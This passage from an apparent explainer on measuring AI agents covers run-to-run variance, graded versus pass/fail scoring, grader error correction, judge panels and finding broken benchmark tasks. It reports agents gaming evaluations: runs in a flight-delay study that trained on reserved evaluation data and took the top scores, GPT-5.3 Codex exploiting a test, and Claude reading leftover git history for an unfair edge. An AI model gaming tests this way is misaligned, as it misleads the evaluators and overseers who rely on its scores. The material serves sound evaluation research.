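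Adding more tasks of the same kind would be very inefficient, because distinguishing a typical pair of neighbouring agents near the top of the ranking would take about 26,000 tasks at the observed rates. About 900 would be enough if the agents disagreed on 11% of them and one agent won 60% of those disagreements. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend adding tasks whose results clearly favour one agent. Evaluators have to select these tasks using other agents or a rule fixed beforehand, because choosing tasks that a favoured agent passed would bias the comparison towards that agent. Removing the tasks that all the leading agents passed or all failed widened the range of scores in the top thirty from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but it did not distinguish any more neighbouring pairs.

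Ranking many agents also creates many chances for a false result. The top thirty entries form 435 pairs, so testing each at the 5% level would produce about 22 false differences on average even if all the agents were equal. Correcting for this reduced the number of significantly different pairs from 194 to 41. Liu and colleagues propose publishing tiers instead of ranks. The entries form three tiers without the correction and two with it. Two agents in the same tier may still differ by an amount that the benchmark is too small to detect.

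### 584 runs of one machine-learning task

A team that needs an agent for one job can't average over hundreds of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied that situation in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, a September 2026 experiment on predicting late flights. Each agent received a working program that estimated whether a US flight would leave at least 15 minutes late from eight facts, including its airline, route and departure time. The agent could change the program and run up to 40 tests on 100,000 flights from 2006 whose outcomes it could see. The researchers then scored the finished program on a million other flights from 2006. The original program scored 0.7148, meaning it ranked a late flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one about 71% of the time.

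The study had three parts. In the first, six agents with six hosted models made 116 runs, three per agent-model pairing. In the second, three agents with two models made 312 runs, 52 per pairing. In the third, the same three agents made 156 runs with a larger model, again 52 per pairing.

In the second part, the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.0107 exceeded the 0.0095 range of the six pairings' averages, so comparisons based on a few runs were unreliable. When three-run averages for two agents on the same model were compared, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

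They estimated how many runs a reliable comparison would need with the power formula above, rounding 2 × 2.80² to 16.

| Comparison | Observed difference | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (GLM-5.3) and smaller model (GLM-5.3 Flash) | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best and worst agent with the larger model | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst agent with the smaller model | 0.0039 | 113 |

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose the widest gaps between agents after seeing the results. Luck tends to enlarge such gaps, so a new comparison of the same agents would probably need more runs. A different calculation gives a number in the same range. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* sets the number of runs so that 80% of the variance in average scores reflects real differences between set-ups. That takes 4(1 − r) / r runs, where r is the share of variance in single-run scores that reflects those differences.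 In the second part of the flight study, the published averages and standard deviations imply that r is about 0.085, so each pairing would need about 43 runs.

The larger model clearly raised the average score, with a 95% interval of 0.0066 to 0.0115 for the gain, but the smaller model would still have scored higher in 28% of comparisons between single runs. The gain was 0.0152 for an agent called pi and 0.0067 and 0.0055 for the other two, so an evaluator who tested only one agent could have misjudged how much the larger model helped.

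Three runs were enough to see some differences in cost. With one model, pi cost an estimated $0.08 per run and Claude Code $1.86, mostly because the model service reused far more of pi's earlier input and charged less for it.

### The highest scores and the best of several attempts

Ten of the 312 runs in the second part broke the rules of the task, and the seven highest scores all came from these ten. Five of them trained their programs on the evaluation flights, which the rules reserved for testing, and scored 0.7855 to 0.8293. The other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they were scoring, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. Without these ten runs, the best score fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

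No agent saw the hidden flights. The programs that trained on the evaluation flights had learned from more recent data and may really have predicted better, but they were not what the task asked for. Excluding the ten runs reduced the spread of the averages only slightly, from 0.0098 to 0.0095. However, a team that kept the highest-scoring program would have chosen one that broke the rules. The researchers found the violations by tracing how every finished program used its data, which could miss kinds of cheating they had not thought of.

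Running an agent a few times can produce a better program, even when there are too few runs to tell which of two agents is better. The researchers calculated what would happen if a team made several attempts, rejected those that broke the rules and kept the one with the best evaluation score. With three attempts, the median score on the hidden flights was 0.0081 higher than with one (95% interval 0.0063 to 0.0098). With ten, it was 0.0136 higher. The extra attempts helped mostly by making unlucky low scores less likely. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076.

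Much of the improvement was specific to 2006. When the researchers applied the rule-abiding programs from the second and third parts to a million flights from 2007, the average gain over the original program fell by two thirds, from 0.0280 to 0.0092. The advantage of choosing the best of three fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022, and 33 of the 446 programs did worse than the original. The hidden test set had not revealed this because its flights were also from 2006, like those the agents used for tuning. More runs would have made the 2006 scores more precise but would not have corrected the problem.

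All of this comes from one task and two hosted services, so other jobs may need far fewer or far more runs.

### Pass or fail, or graded credit

The flight task has a continuous score, while most agent benchmarks record only a pass or a fail. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) argues that pass/fail scoring loses information in two ways. A few hundred passes and fails are too coarse to separate similar agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the smallest difference the paper's test could detect was about 6.3 points, but adjacent agents in the top ten were never more than 1.4 points apart. Pass/fail scoring also doesn't record how far an agent exceeds the standard, so all agents that exceed it look the same.

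The second problem was demonstrated using ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests scored on a continuous scale. The same published runs were scored in four ways.

| Scoring rule | Distinguishable tiers among the top ten |
|---|---|
| Official contest score | 3 |
| Pass if at least as good as the median human | 1 |
| Partial credit up to the median human | 1 |
| Graded credit that continues above the median human | 3 |

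Nearly half of the runs beat the median human, and the two scores that give no further credit above that level could not distinguish among those runs. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score split the ten best newer models into two tiers, but 89% of the older models then scored zero on every task.

For quantities such as speed, Dong and colleagues propose the score

log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base),

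where J is the agent's result, J_base is a baseline and J_ref is the result of an expert or a reference solution. The score can't fall below 0 or exceed 3, and invalid work scores 0. If the expert makes a program twice as fast, an agent that also doubles its speed scores 1, and one that makes it four times as fast scores 2. The logarithm gives equal credit for each doubling, and the upper limit prevents one extreme result from dominating the average.

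In an experiment to see what information current tests discard, four models each attempted 13 Terminal-Bench tasks three times. The tests for these tasks already measured a quantity, such as speedup. Pass-or-fail scoring could not separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, all three passed every time, but Opus's median speedup was 10.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for each of the other two, which was about the same as the reference solution.

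That is good evidence of a difference on one task, but the evidence that graded credit ranks the models better overall is weaker. Graded credit separated only one of the three tied pairs, Opus and Gemini (p = 0.031), and that difference was not significant among passing runs alone.

Graded credit also did not help on every benchmark. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring produced four tiers and graded credit only three, because a few extreme results made the graded scores noisier. On SWE-fficiency, which tests agents on speeding up existing software, both methods produced four tiers, while the benchmark's own continuous score produced only one. So how a benchmark combines its continuous results can matter as much as whether it records them.

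Many tasks have no natural quantity, such as speed, to grade. Dong and colleagues found one in 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and in none of the 80 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and τ²-bench. Even where a quantity exists, improving it may have little value. Most people gain little if a database query that already responds instantly becomes ten times faster, so the benchmark's designer has to decide whether to credit the extra speed.

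The flight study used a fully continuous score, but telling its agents apart would still have taken dozens of runs, because finer scoring does not remove luck. Its highest scores also came from runs that broke the rules, and a scale that rewards extreme results gives such runs more influence. Dong and colleagues found two similar cases, in which GPT-5.3 Codex passed a test by exploiting it. They require work to pass a strict validity check before it earns any graded credit.

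An average of graded scores also may not show whether an agent scores higher because it fails less often or because its successful runs are better. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* therefore analyses the failure rate separately from the scores of successful runs, and evaluators who adopt graded credit could report both.

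## Errors and inconsistency in the grader

Statistical comparisons of agents assume the grader's verdicts are correct, but some verdicts are false fails (correct work marked wrong) or false passes (wrong work marked correct). Regrading the same work reveals errors that vary between gradings, but not errors the grader repeats every time.

### Tests, state checks, model judges and people

Software tests nearly always grade the same work the same way. Their errors come from what they check, since a test can miss a fault that its inputs never trigger or require a detail that the instructions didn't mention. A final-state check, which compares the files or database records an agent leaves behind with an expected result, is also highly repeatable. However, it can miss steps that leave no record and reject a valid result that its designer didn't foresee.

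Model judges work better for open-ended tasks but are less repeatable. People can recognise faults that aren't on a checklist, but they interpret standards differently. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners used the official marking rules to score the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Their agreement was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

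In *Veritas* (November 2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues audited the official graders of six agent benchmarks. To get work they already knew was right or wrong, they altered the reference solution for most tasks. Removing a required step or changing a value usually produces a near miss, which a good grader should fail, while adding a harmless step produces correct work in a different form, which it should pass. For Agents' Last Exam, a language model read the graders' code and proposed counterexamples. The table counts only faults that appeared when the researchers ran the real grader.

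| Benchmark | Grader | Tasks audited | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | A separate program for each task | 82 | 27 tasks pass wrong work or fail correct work |
| τ²-bench | Final-state comparison and expected actions | 146 | 33 tasks pass a near miss; on 24 others, doing nothing passes the database comparison |
| DeepSWE | Hand-written checks for each task | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes missing |
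| MCP-Atlas | One model judge for all tasks | 500 | On 72 tasks, grading the same answer twice gives two different verdicts; on 47, the judge fails a correct answer in other words |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tests of the final state | 66 | 6 tasks accept defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | Tests of the final state | 70 | 3 tasks accept defective output |

Most of the faults made the graders too lenient. On 33 τ²-bench tasks, the grader passed at least one near miss, and it caught only about half of the near misses on those tasks. On the 24 others, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, and for 23 of them the grader checks only the database, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. One grader in Agents' Last Exam compared five totals from a set of transactions but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to work that assigned every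 transaction to "unknown customer".

The MCP-Atlas judge compares an agent's answer with a list of reference facts. At temperature 0, it gave different verdicts on 72 of 500 tasks when it graded identical input twice. On 25 tasks, it did not accept every reference fact even when the answer repeated them word for word. Its instructions allow numbers to differ by up to 5%, but it failed values 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values 6% off on 40. Some of these errors may be noise, since the judge can change its verdict when it grades the same input again.

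Software tests were not perfectly stable either. On 2 of 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks, verdicts changed between three repeats of the same tests.

The audit shows that these graders can be wrong, but it doesn't measure how often they misjudge agents' real work. Agents may rarely produce a reference solution with one block missing, and they may make mistakes that Zhang and colleagues did not imitate.

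### The observed pass rate

Passing a task and doing it correctly are different things once the grader can err. Let p be the probability that the agent's work is correct, s the probability that correct work passes, and f the probability that wrong work passes. The observed pass rate is then

q = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose an agent does correct work in 60% of runs, and the grader passes 90% of correct work and 5% of wrong work. Correct work contributes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the pass rate, and wrong work contributes 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, so the agent's pass rate is 56%.

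A second agent that does correct work in 70% of runs would score 64.5% with the same grader, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to an observed gap of 8.5. The formula can be rewritten as q = f + (s − f)p, which shows that grading errors multiply every true gap by s − f, here 0.85. If the variation between runs stays the same, detecting the same true difference takes about 38% more runs than with an error-free grader (1/0.85² ≈ 1.38). With s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, it would take almost three times as many.

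By the same numbers, the grader fails 44% of the first agent's runs. The work is correct in 6% of all runs and wrong in the other 38%, so about 14% of the failures are false fails.

### An audit of 150 failed computer-use runs

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined such failures in real results in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. In July 2026, they took 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had marked as failed. Two language models examined every trajectory, including its screenshots. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the trajectories, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure.

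They concluded that 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The agent had done the task correctly in 10.7% of cases, and the task was broken in another 4.7%. They had too little evidence to judge a further 3.3%.

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct work | Broken task | Wrong fail verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
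| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

WebArena and AssistantBench had the same error rate for different reasons. WebArena's answer matching rejected acceptable answers, such as a correct list of book recommendations from a forum. AssistantBench agents work on the live web, where they ran into broken search engines and CAPTCHAs. One OSWorld task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

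The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. Five wrong verdicts out of 23 give a 95% interval of about 10% to 42%, and none out of 24 is compatible with a rate as high as 14%. On the 104 trajectories that all four reviewers assessed (the two models and the two groups of people), the share considered wrongly failed ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the reviewer. The overall interval of 10.4% to 22.0% accounts for the limited sample but not for the choice of reviewers.

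The 15.3% also can't be applied to stronger agents. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, an agent that does correct work in 90% of runs would fail 18.5% of them, and almost half of those failures would be false. The grader's error rates would be the same, but the agent would produce less wrong work for it to fail. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit gives no estimate of false passes.

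### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows s and f can solve the formula for the true success rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the first example, this gives (0.56 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.6. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the method to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to use an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. The evaluator estimates s and f from a calibration set of work that people have already marked as correct or wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction with a confidence interval.

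The correction is unreliable when the calibration set is small. Suppose the set contains 20 pieces of wrong work and the judge passes one. The estimate of f is 5%, but a true value of 20% could also give the same result. With f at 20%, the corrected success rate would be 51% instead of 60%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports an extreme case, an audit of film recommendations that estimated one of the judge's two error rates from three labelled examples. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

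Dividing by s − f also magnifies errors in the observed pass rate, q. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small. A standard error of 1.5 points in q becomes 1.8 points in the corrected rate if s − f is 0.85, but 5 points if it is 0.3.

Even precise estimates can mislead if s and f differ between agents. Suppose a new version of the first agent raises its true success rate from 60% to 65%, but more often uses methods that the grader doesn't recognise, so s falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Its observed pass rate is 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.05, or 53.8%, which is about 2 points lower than before even though the agent improved. If the evaluator corrects both scores with the old values of s and f, the new version appears to succeed in 57.4% of runs, and the apparent decline grows to 2.6 points.

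*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) derives this result in general. It notes that the danger is greatest when comparing successive versions of an agent, because the true difference between them is usually small and a modest change in the grader's error rates can exceed it. Evaluators therefore need marked examples from each agent they compare.

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models write data science projects and grade them. A model scored its own final project about 9 percentage points higher than the other models did. Using one of the compared models as the judge could therefore create a score gap between agents of equal ability.

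### Grading the same result several times

To measure grader noise, an evaluator stores the finished work from each run and grades every result several times, keeping the judge and its instructions the same. For one task, the variance of a single grade of a single run then splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between runs of the average grade + average variance of repeated grades.

Here "average grade" means the average over unlimited gradings of the same result. The first part reflects differences in the agent's work as this grader scores it, and the second is grader noise. Suppose an agent writes a report three times, and a model judge gives each version three scores out of 100.

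| Result | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Average | Variance of the grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 57 | 60 | 63 | 60 | 9 |
| Run 2 | 64 | 70 | 76 | 70 | 36 |
| Run 3 | 77 | 80 | 83 | 80 | 9 |

The average variance of the repeated grades is (9 + 36 + 9) / 3 = 18. The averages of 60, 70 and 80 have a variance of 100, but part of that is grading noise, because each average comes from only three grades. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) removes this noise by subtracting the grader's variance divided by the number of grades, here 18 / 3 = 6. The variance between runs is therefore 94. A single run graded once has a total variance of 94 + 18 = 112, and the grader contributes about 16% of it.

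This split helps an evaluator decide whether to spend a budget on more runs or more grades. With R runs, each graded M times, the variance of the mean is (94 + 18/M) / R. Grading the three runs once each would give a standard error of 6.1 points. Grading them three times each would reduce it only to 5.8, while nine runs graded once each would reduce it to 3.5, because extra grades shrink only the grading term and extra runs shrink both terms. Repeated grading is worthwhile when a run costs far more than a grade, or when the evaluator needs to know how noisy the grader is.

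The same method works for pass/fail grades. If a result passes in a fraction g of its gradings, the variance of those grades is g(1 − g).

### How repeatable model judges are

A judge whose verdicts on individual tasks vary can still produce a stable total score. The MCP-Atlas judge gave different verdicts on 14.4% of tasks when it graded identical input twice. Half of that share, 0.072, estimates the average variance of a repeated verdict. If the noise is independent across tasks, it adds a standard deviation of only about 1.2 percentage points to a score on 500 tasks (√(0.072 / 500) ≈ 0.012). In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions whose answers are lists, a judge graded 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 86% and 90% of the answers received the same score every time, and each model's average moved by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

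Grading noise matters more when a decision depends on one piece of work. When the same grader scored the same final project three times in Alexander's experiment, the scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. About half of the change from one round of revision to the next was within the grader's noise, so an agent that kept revising until its score rose could stop after a lucky grade.

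The rule for combining judgments can also increase the noise. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write follow-up papers on open scientific problems, and a judge answered a long list of questions about each paper. A paper met a condition only if it passed every question under that condition. Two judges each graded the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times to 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 to only 57.7%. Yet Opus was more consistent on individual questions. The few answers it changed were more often ones that decided the result, whereas Astra more often changed answers about papers that were failing anyway.

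The person or model that writes the marking criteria is another source of variation. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote a checklist for each programming task and a model judge applied it to patches. When the judge graded 400 patches five times with fixed checklists, its verdicts varied on 4.8% of the criteria, and a patch's score had a standard deviation of 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the agent wrote new checklists for the same tasks, the standard deviation was 0.081, about four times as large. Repeating only the grading with fixed checklists would have missed most of this variation.

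Gerek and colleagues also found that middling scores for patches varied almost three times as much as high scores. Evaluators who re-grade only clear successes will therefore underestimate the noise. Letting the judge reason for longer made its verdicts less repeatable, but the experiment did not show which setting was more accurate.

Few studies measure the agent and the judge separately. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, repeated both whole runs and the grading of fixed trajectories. For GPT-5.4, the standard deviation was 1.21 points across whole runs and 0.95 across re-gradings. For Kimi 2.6, it was 0.70 and 0.79. A whole run includes grading, so its true variation can't be smaller than that of re-grading alone in the same set-up. Kimi's lower figure for whole runs shows how rough estimates from three repeats are. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for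 voice agents, separated tasks, runs and repeated judgments in one statistical model. Differences between runs were the largest source of variance, at 40% to 80% of the total for scores from a model judge.

### A consistent grader and an agent that looks unreliable

Suppose an agent always solves a certain task, using method A in 70% of runs and method B in the other 30%. Both methods are valid, but the grader's designer thought only of method A, so the grader rejects B every time.

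The agent's pass rate is 70%. Its within-task variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and its chance of passing five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or 17%. An evaluator who re-grades the stored results will find no grader noise, because each result gets the same verdict every time. The evaluator will then attribute all 0.21 to the agent's runs, even though those runs differ only in the method the agent chooses and its true success rate is 100%.

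Collecting more data makes the score more precise but doesn't correct the error. After 1,000 runs, the standard error is only 1.4 points, but the score is still about 70%. Grading each result 100 times doesn't change that. In the earlier formula, s is 0.7 for this agent on this task, regardless of the number of runs or grades.

Other agents could be equally capable and get very different scores.

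| Agent's choice of method | True success rate | Pass rate | Within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| A in 70% of runs, B in 30% | 100% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Always B | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The third agent appears unable to do the task. If its developers instructed it to prefer method A, its score would rise from 0% to 100% even though it had become no better at the task. Finding the grader's error requires checking the rejected work against the task's instructions or grading it in a different way.

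Vague tasks can have the same effect. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes programming benchmarks built from Meta's own code. Engineers reviewed 58 verdicts from a model judge and found five wrong, all of them false fails. In each case, the judge penalised the agent for not matching details, such as particular values, that were in the developers' solution but not in the task description. An agent that guessed such a detail correctly in only some runs would seem unreliable, even if all its work met the description.

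### Panels of judges

Evaluators often try to reduce grading errors by collecting several judgments and taking the majority or the average. This works well when the errors are independent. If three judges each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if they all misjudge the same 10% of the work, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

Asking one judge repeatedly removes only its random noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small, older OpenAI models choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the choices differed from the judge's majority choice. It took eleven votes to reach a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so clearer cases should need fewer votes. The majority choice can still be wrong. One of the models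 favoured whichever answer came first, and extra votes with the answers in the same order would repeat that preference.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluation services, found that scores from identical tests of a student chatbot could change by 10% to 15% from one day to the next. It combined three judges, each given a differently worded version of the same instructions, which cut the variance by at least half. Three fully independent judges of equal quality would cut it by two thirds.

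Using different models as judges can also reduce the effect of any one judge's preferences. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) isolates the variance that arises when particular judges favour particular systems. Adding judges reduces this variance to the extent that their preferences differ, but adding test questions doesn't, because the same judge will tend to favour the same system on the new questions. In Shahidi and colleagues' work, a Claude judge scored agents about 11.5 points higher than a GPT judge but ranked them identically. Averaging the two would have produced an intermediate score without establishing which level was right.

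Different models still share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on short language questions, each labeled by 100 people. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of the 100 people. The formula that converts repeated runs into an equivalent number of separate tasks also applies to judges, so k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. An unlimited panel with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one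 such case. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions, about the same as its best member. On a second set of questions, it was less accurate than its best member (77.7% against 84.2%). More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

People disagree on many of Kohli's questions, which are also much shorter than an agent's trajectory, so panels that grade agents may do better or worse. The Thai bar exam study found a similar pattern on longer work. Three leading models agreed with each other more than the three examiners did (0.77 against 0.36), because the models converged on the interpretation that most of the examiners favoured. On the disputed answers, none of the 26 models reproduced the minority interpretation. Choosing judges for their agreement with each other, or with the majority of experts, would hide the disagreement among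 experts.

Even when a panel's members agree, its verdicts therefore still need checking against the judgments of people who know the work. Lee and colleagues checked their judge, which combines four gradings by majority vote, by asking the scientists behind the original papers to criticise the agents' submissions. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' points about whether a submission had met its goal. On scientific quality and impact, the judge's questions covered only 75% of the scientists' points, and its verdicts matched 64% of those covered.

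## Finding defective tasks from patterns in repeated results

Reviewers can use repeated results to find broken tasks that careful reading misses, although the results alone can't prove that a task is defective. In 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of the 1,699 SWE-bench tasks from which OpenAI selected the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Two years later, OpenAI looked closely at tasks that one model did not pass reliably and found serious faults in 82 of the 500.

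### No passes in many runs

If strong agents never pass a task in 100 attempts, the task may be too hard for them, or the grader may reject every solution that an agent could reach from the instruction. Anthropic advises that with leading models, a pass rate of zero over 100 attempts usually means that the task is broken, but it gives no figures for how often this rule of thumb holds. At 95% confidence, no passes in 100 independent runs rules out a success rate above about 3%, while no passes in ten runs rules out only rates above about 26%.

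A quick check is to run the grader on a reference solution, one already known to be correct. If the solution fails, the grader or the environment is at fault. If it passes, the grader may still reject every other correct solution. In the pylint task described earlier, for example, the developers' own fix passes because it contains the function name that the tests import, but the instruction doesn't mention that name.

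In *Good Benchmarks*, a guide based on building Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) asks whether the reference solution works out the answer the way an agent would have to. A solution that writes down the answer without investigating may depend on facts that the agent never receives.

Bercovich also suggests temporarily adding the intended method and some hints to the instruction. If the agent still fails, the grader is suspect. If it passes after learning which method to use, it may have faced a fair but difficult choice, but if it passes only after learning an arbitrary function name, the task has a hidden requirement.

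### Failures that share one answer

There are usually many ways to fail a task, so when most failed runs end with the same answer, that answer may be right and the grader wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a programming task whose instructions specified a single space where the hidden test required two. Every agent that followed that instruction would fail in the same way.

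But repeated runs can also share a real mistake. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 research tasks that physicists wrote from their own projects. On a task about electrons in a quantum dot, all three runs of GPT-6 Astra left out a physical effect called screening. The reviewers judged this a genuine physics error, although they noted that an inexperienced person might have made it too.

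An evaluator can tell these cases apart by showing the shared answer to an expert who has not seen the expected answer, and asking whether it satisfies the instruction. Bercovich offers a related test of the instruction itself. If two experts each wrote a grader from the instruction, any work that passed one grader should also pass the other.

Some cases remain unclear even after expert review. In another FrontierPhysics task, all three runs missed an approximation implied by a phrase about the experimental set-up. The reviewers counted this against the agent but also called the assumption unclear.

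### Scores in two clusters

On tasks with partial credit or a continuous score, the scores sometimes fall into a high group and a low group, with few in between. This can happen on a sound task if success depends on one discovery that the agent makes in only some runs. It can also happen because the grader recognises only one of two valid methods, as with methods A and B earlier, or because the high-scoring runs broke the rules, as in the flight-delay experiment.

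The environment can also split runs into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the git history (a record of changes to the files) left behind by earlier runs. Runs that started with this history would score higher than runs that started without it.

The evaluator can label each run with its method, machine and place in the sequence, then see which label separates the two groups. If the groups used different methods, someone should check the low-scoring work by hand. If they ran on different machines or at different points in the sequence, the evaluator should repeat the runs from identical clean copies.

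Sometimes the difference is trivial. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, a grader rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. An agent that rounded its answer in some runs and not in others would appear to succeed only some of the time. Claude Opus 4.5's score on the benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold. Because the scaffold changed too, the rise doesn't show how much the faults alone had lowered the score.

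### Stronger agents fail where weaker agents pass

Agents that do well on the rest of a benchmark should usually do better than other agents on a sound task. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found several tasks where stronger agents could do worse. The instructions told agents to optimise until they reached a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions, including Claude, scored worse than models that ignored the stated target.

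Psychologists have long used this pattern to find bad exam questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to nine AI benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' results on it and the models' total scores. If a benchmark measures a single ability, that correlation should be positive, so they flagged questions where it was negative. They also used two statistics based on correlations between pairs of questions.

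Experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions flagged on a benchmark. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and no single statistic found all the faulty questions. Such faults can greatly change a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top among the models compared after the earlier reviewers revised GSM8K.

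Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a more flexible version of the Rasch model. The Rasch model assumes that the chance of success always rises with ability. Their version is

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where P is the chance that a model's answer matches the answer key, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a controls how sharply P changes with ability. A very weak model matches the key with probability c and a very strong one with probability d.

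Land and Bikel fitted two curves to each question. The chance of matching the answer key rises towards certainty with ability in the first curve, where d is set to 1, and falls towards zero in the second, where d is set to 0. They flagged a question if the second curve fitted better, because this means that stronger models are less likely to match the key.

They tested the method with 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong key, not counting questions with no single best answer. Of all the flagged questions, 81% were wrong or ambiguous, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. A much simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models' answers differed from the key, was right for 91.5% of its top 200.

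These figures depend on GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models to decide which answer keys were wrong. The flagging method also relies on strong models disagreeing with the key. If those models shared a mistake, the method could flag a sound question and GPT-5.4 could then wrongly confirm that its key was wrong. The experts in the study by Truong and colleagues provide a more independent check.

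Both studies examined question benchmarks. Agent benchmarks are harder to screen this way because evaluators often have results from only a few agents. If the true correlation between a task and the total score is 0.3, a sample of ten agents would show a negative correlation by chance about 20% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time for 114 agents. Repeating runs gives a more precise success rate for each agent but doesn't increase the number of agents. The method also can't assess a task that every agent passes or every agent fails, because a correlation can only be calculated if results vary between agents. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 questions for a similar reason.

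A sound task can also produce a negative correlation if it needs an unusual skill, because the method assumes that one ability explains most of the results. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) notes other problems with AI benchmarks, including mixed score types, missing results and systematic grading errors. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore treats statistical flags as a guide for reviewers rather than proof of a fault.

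### A trivial change with a large effect

Bercovich also recommends examining a task more closely when its pass rate shifts sharply after a small change, such as a new package version, a preinstalled library or a slight hint. The original task may have depended on a detail that the instruction should have included. Some task authors deliberately create this problem by deleting words from a working instruction until agents fail, which makes the task harder only by withholding information.

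Luck is another possible explanation, especially if the evaluator searches many tasks for large changes. If all 500 tasks in a benchmark had a 50% success rate, about six of them would gain or lose at least six passes between one set of ten runs and the next, even with no change to the tasks. The evaluator therefore needs to rerun both versions of any task that stands out.

If the difference persists, the next step is to add only the disputed fact to the original instruction. If that one sentence makes a very hard task very easy, the task was mostly testing whether the agent knew the fact. Bercovich considers such a task weak even if specialists consider the fact standard knowledge. If no missing fact explains the difference, the agent may be sensitive to small changes in its surroundings, which is worth knowing and is not a reason to remove the task.

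### Failures at a time or memory limit

If nearly all the failed runs on a task ended at the same time limit, or when the machine ran out of memory, the failures may have a common cause. Anthropic warns that such runs are not independent, so ten of them provide much less evidence about the agent than ten separate mistakes would.

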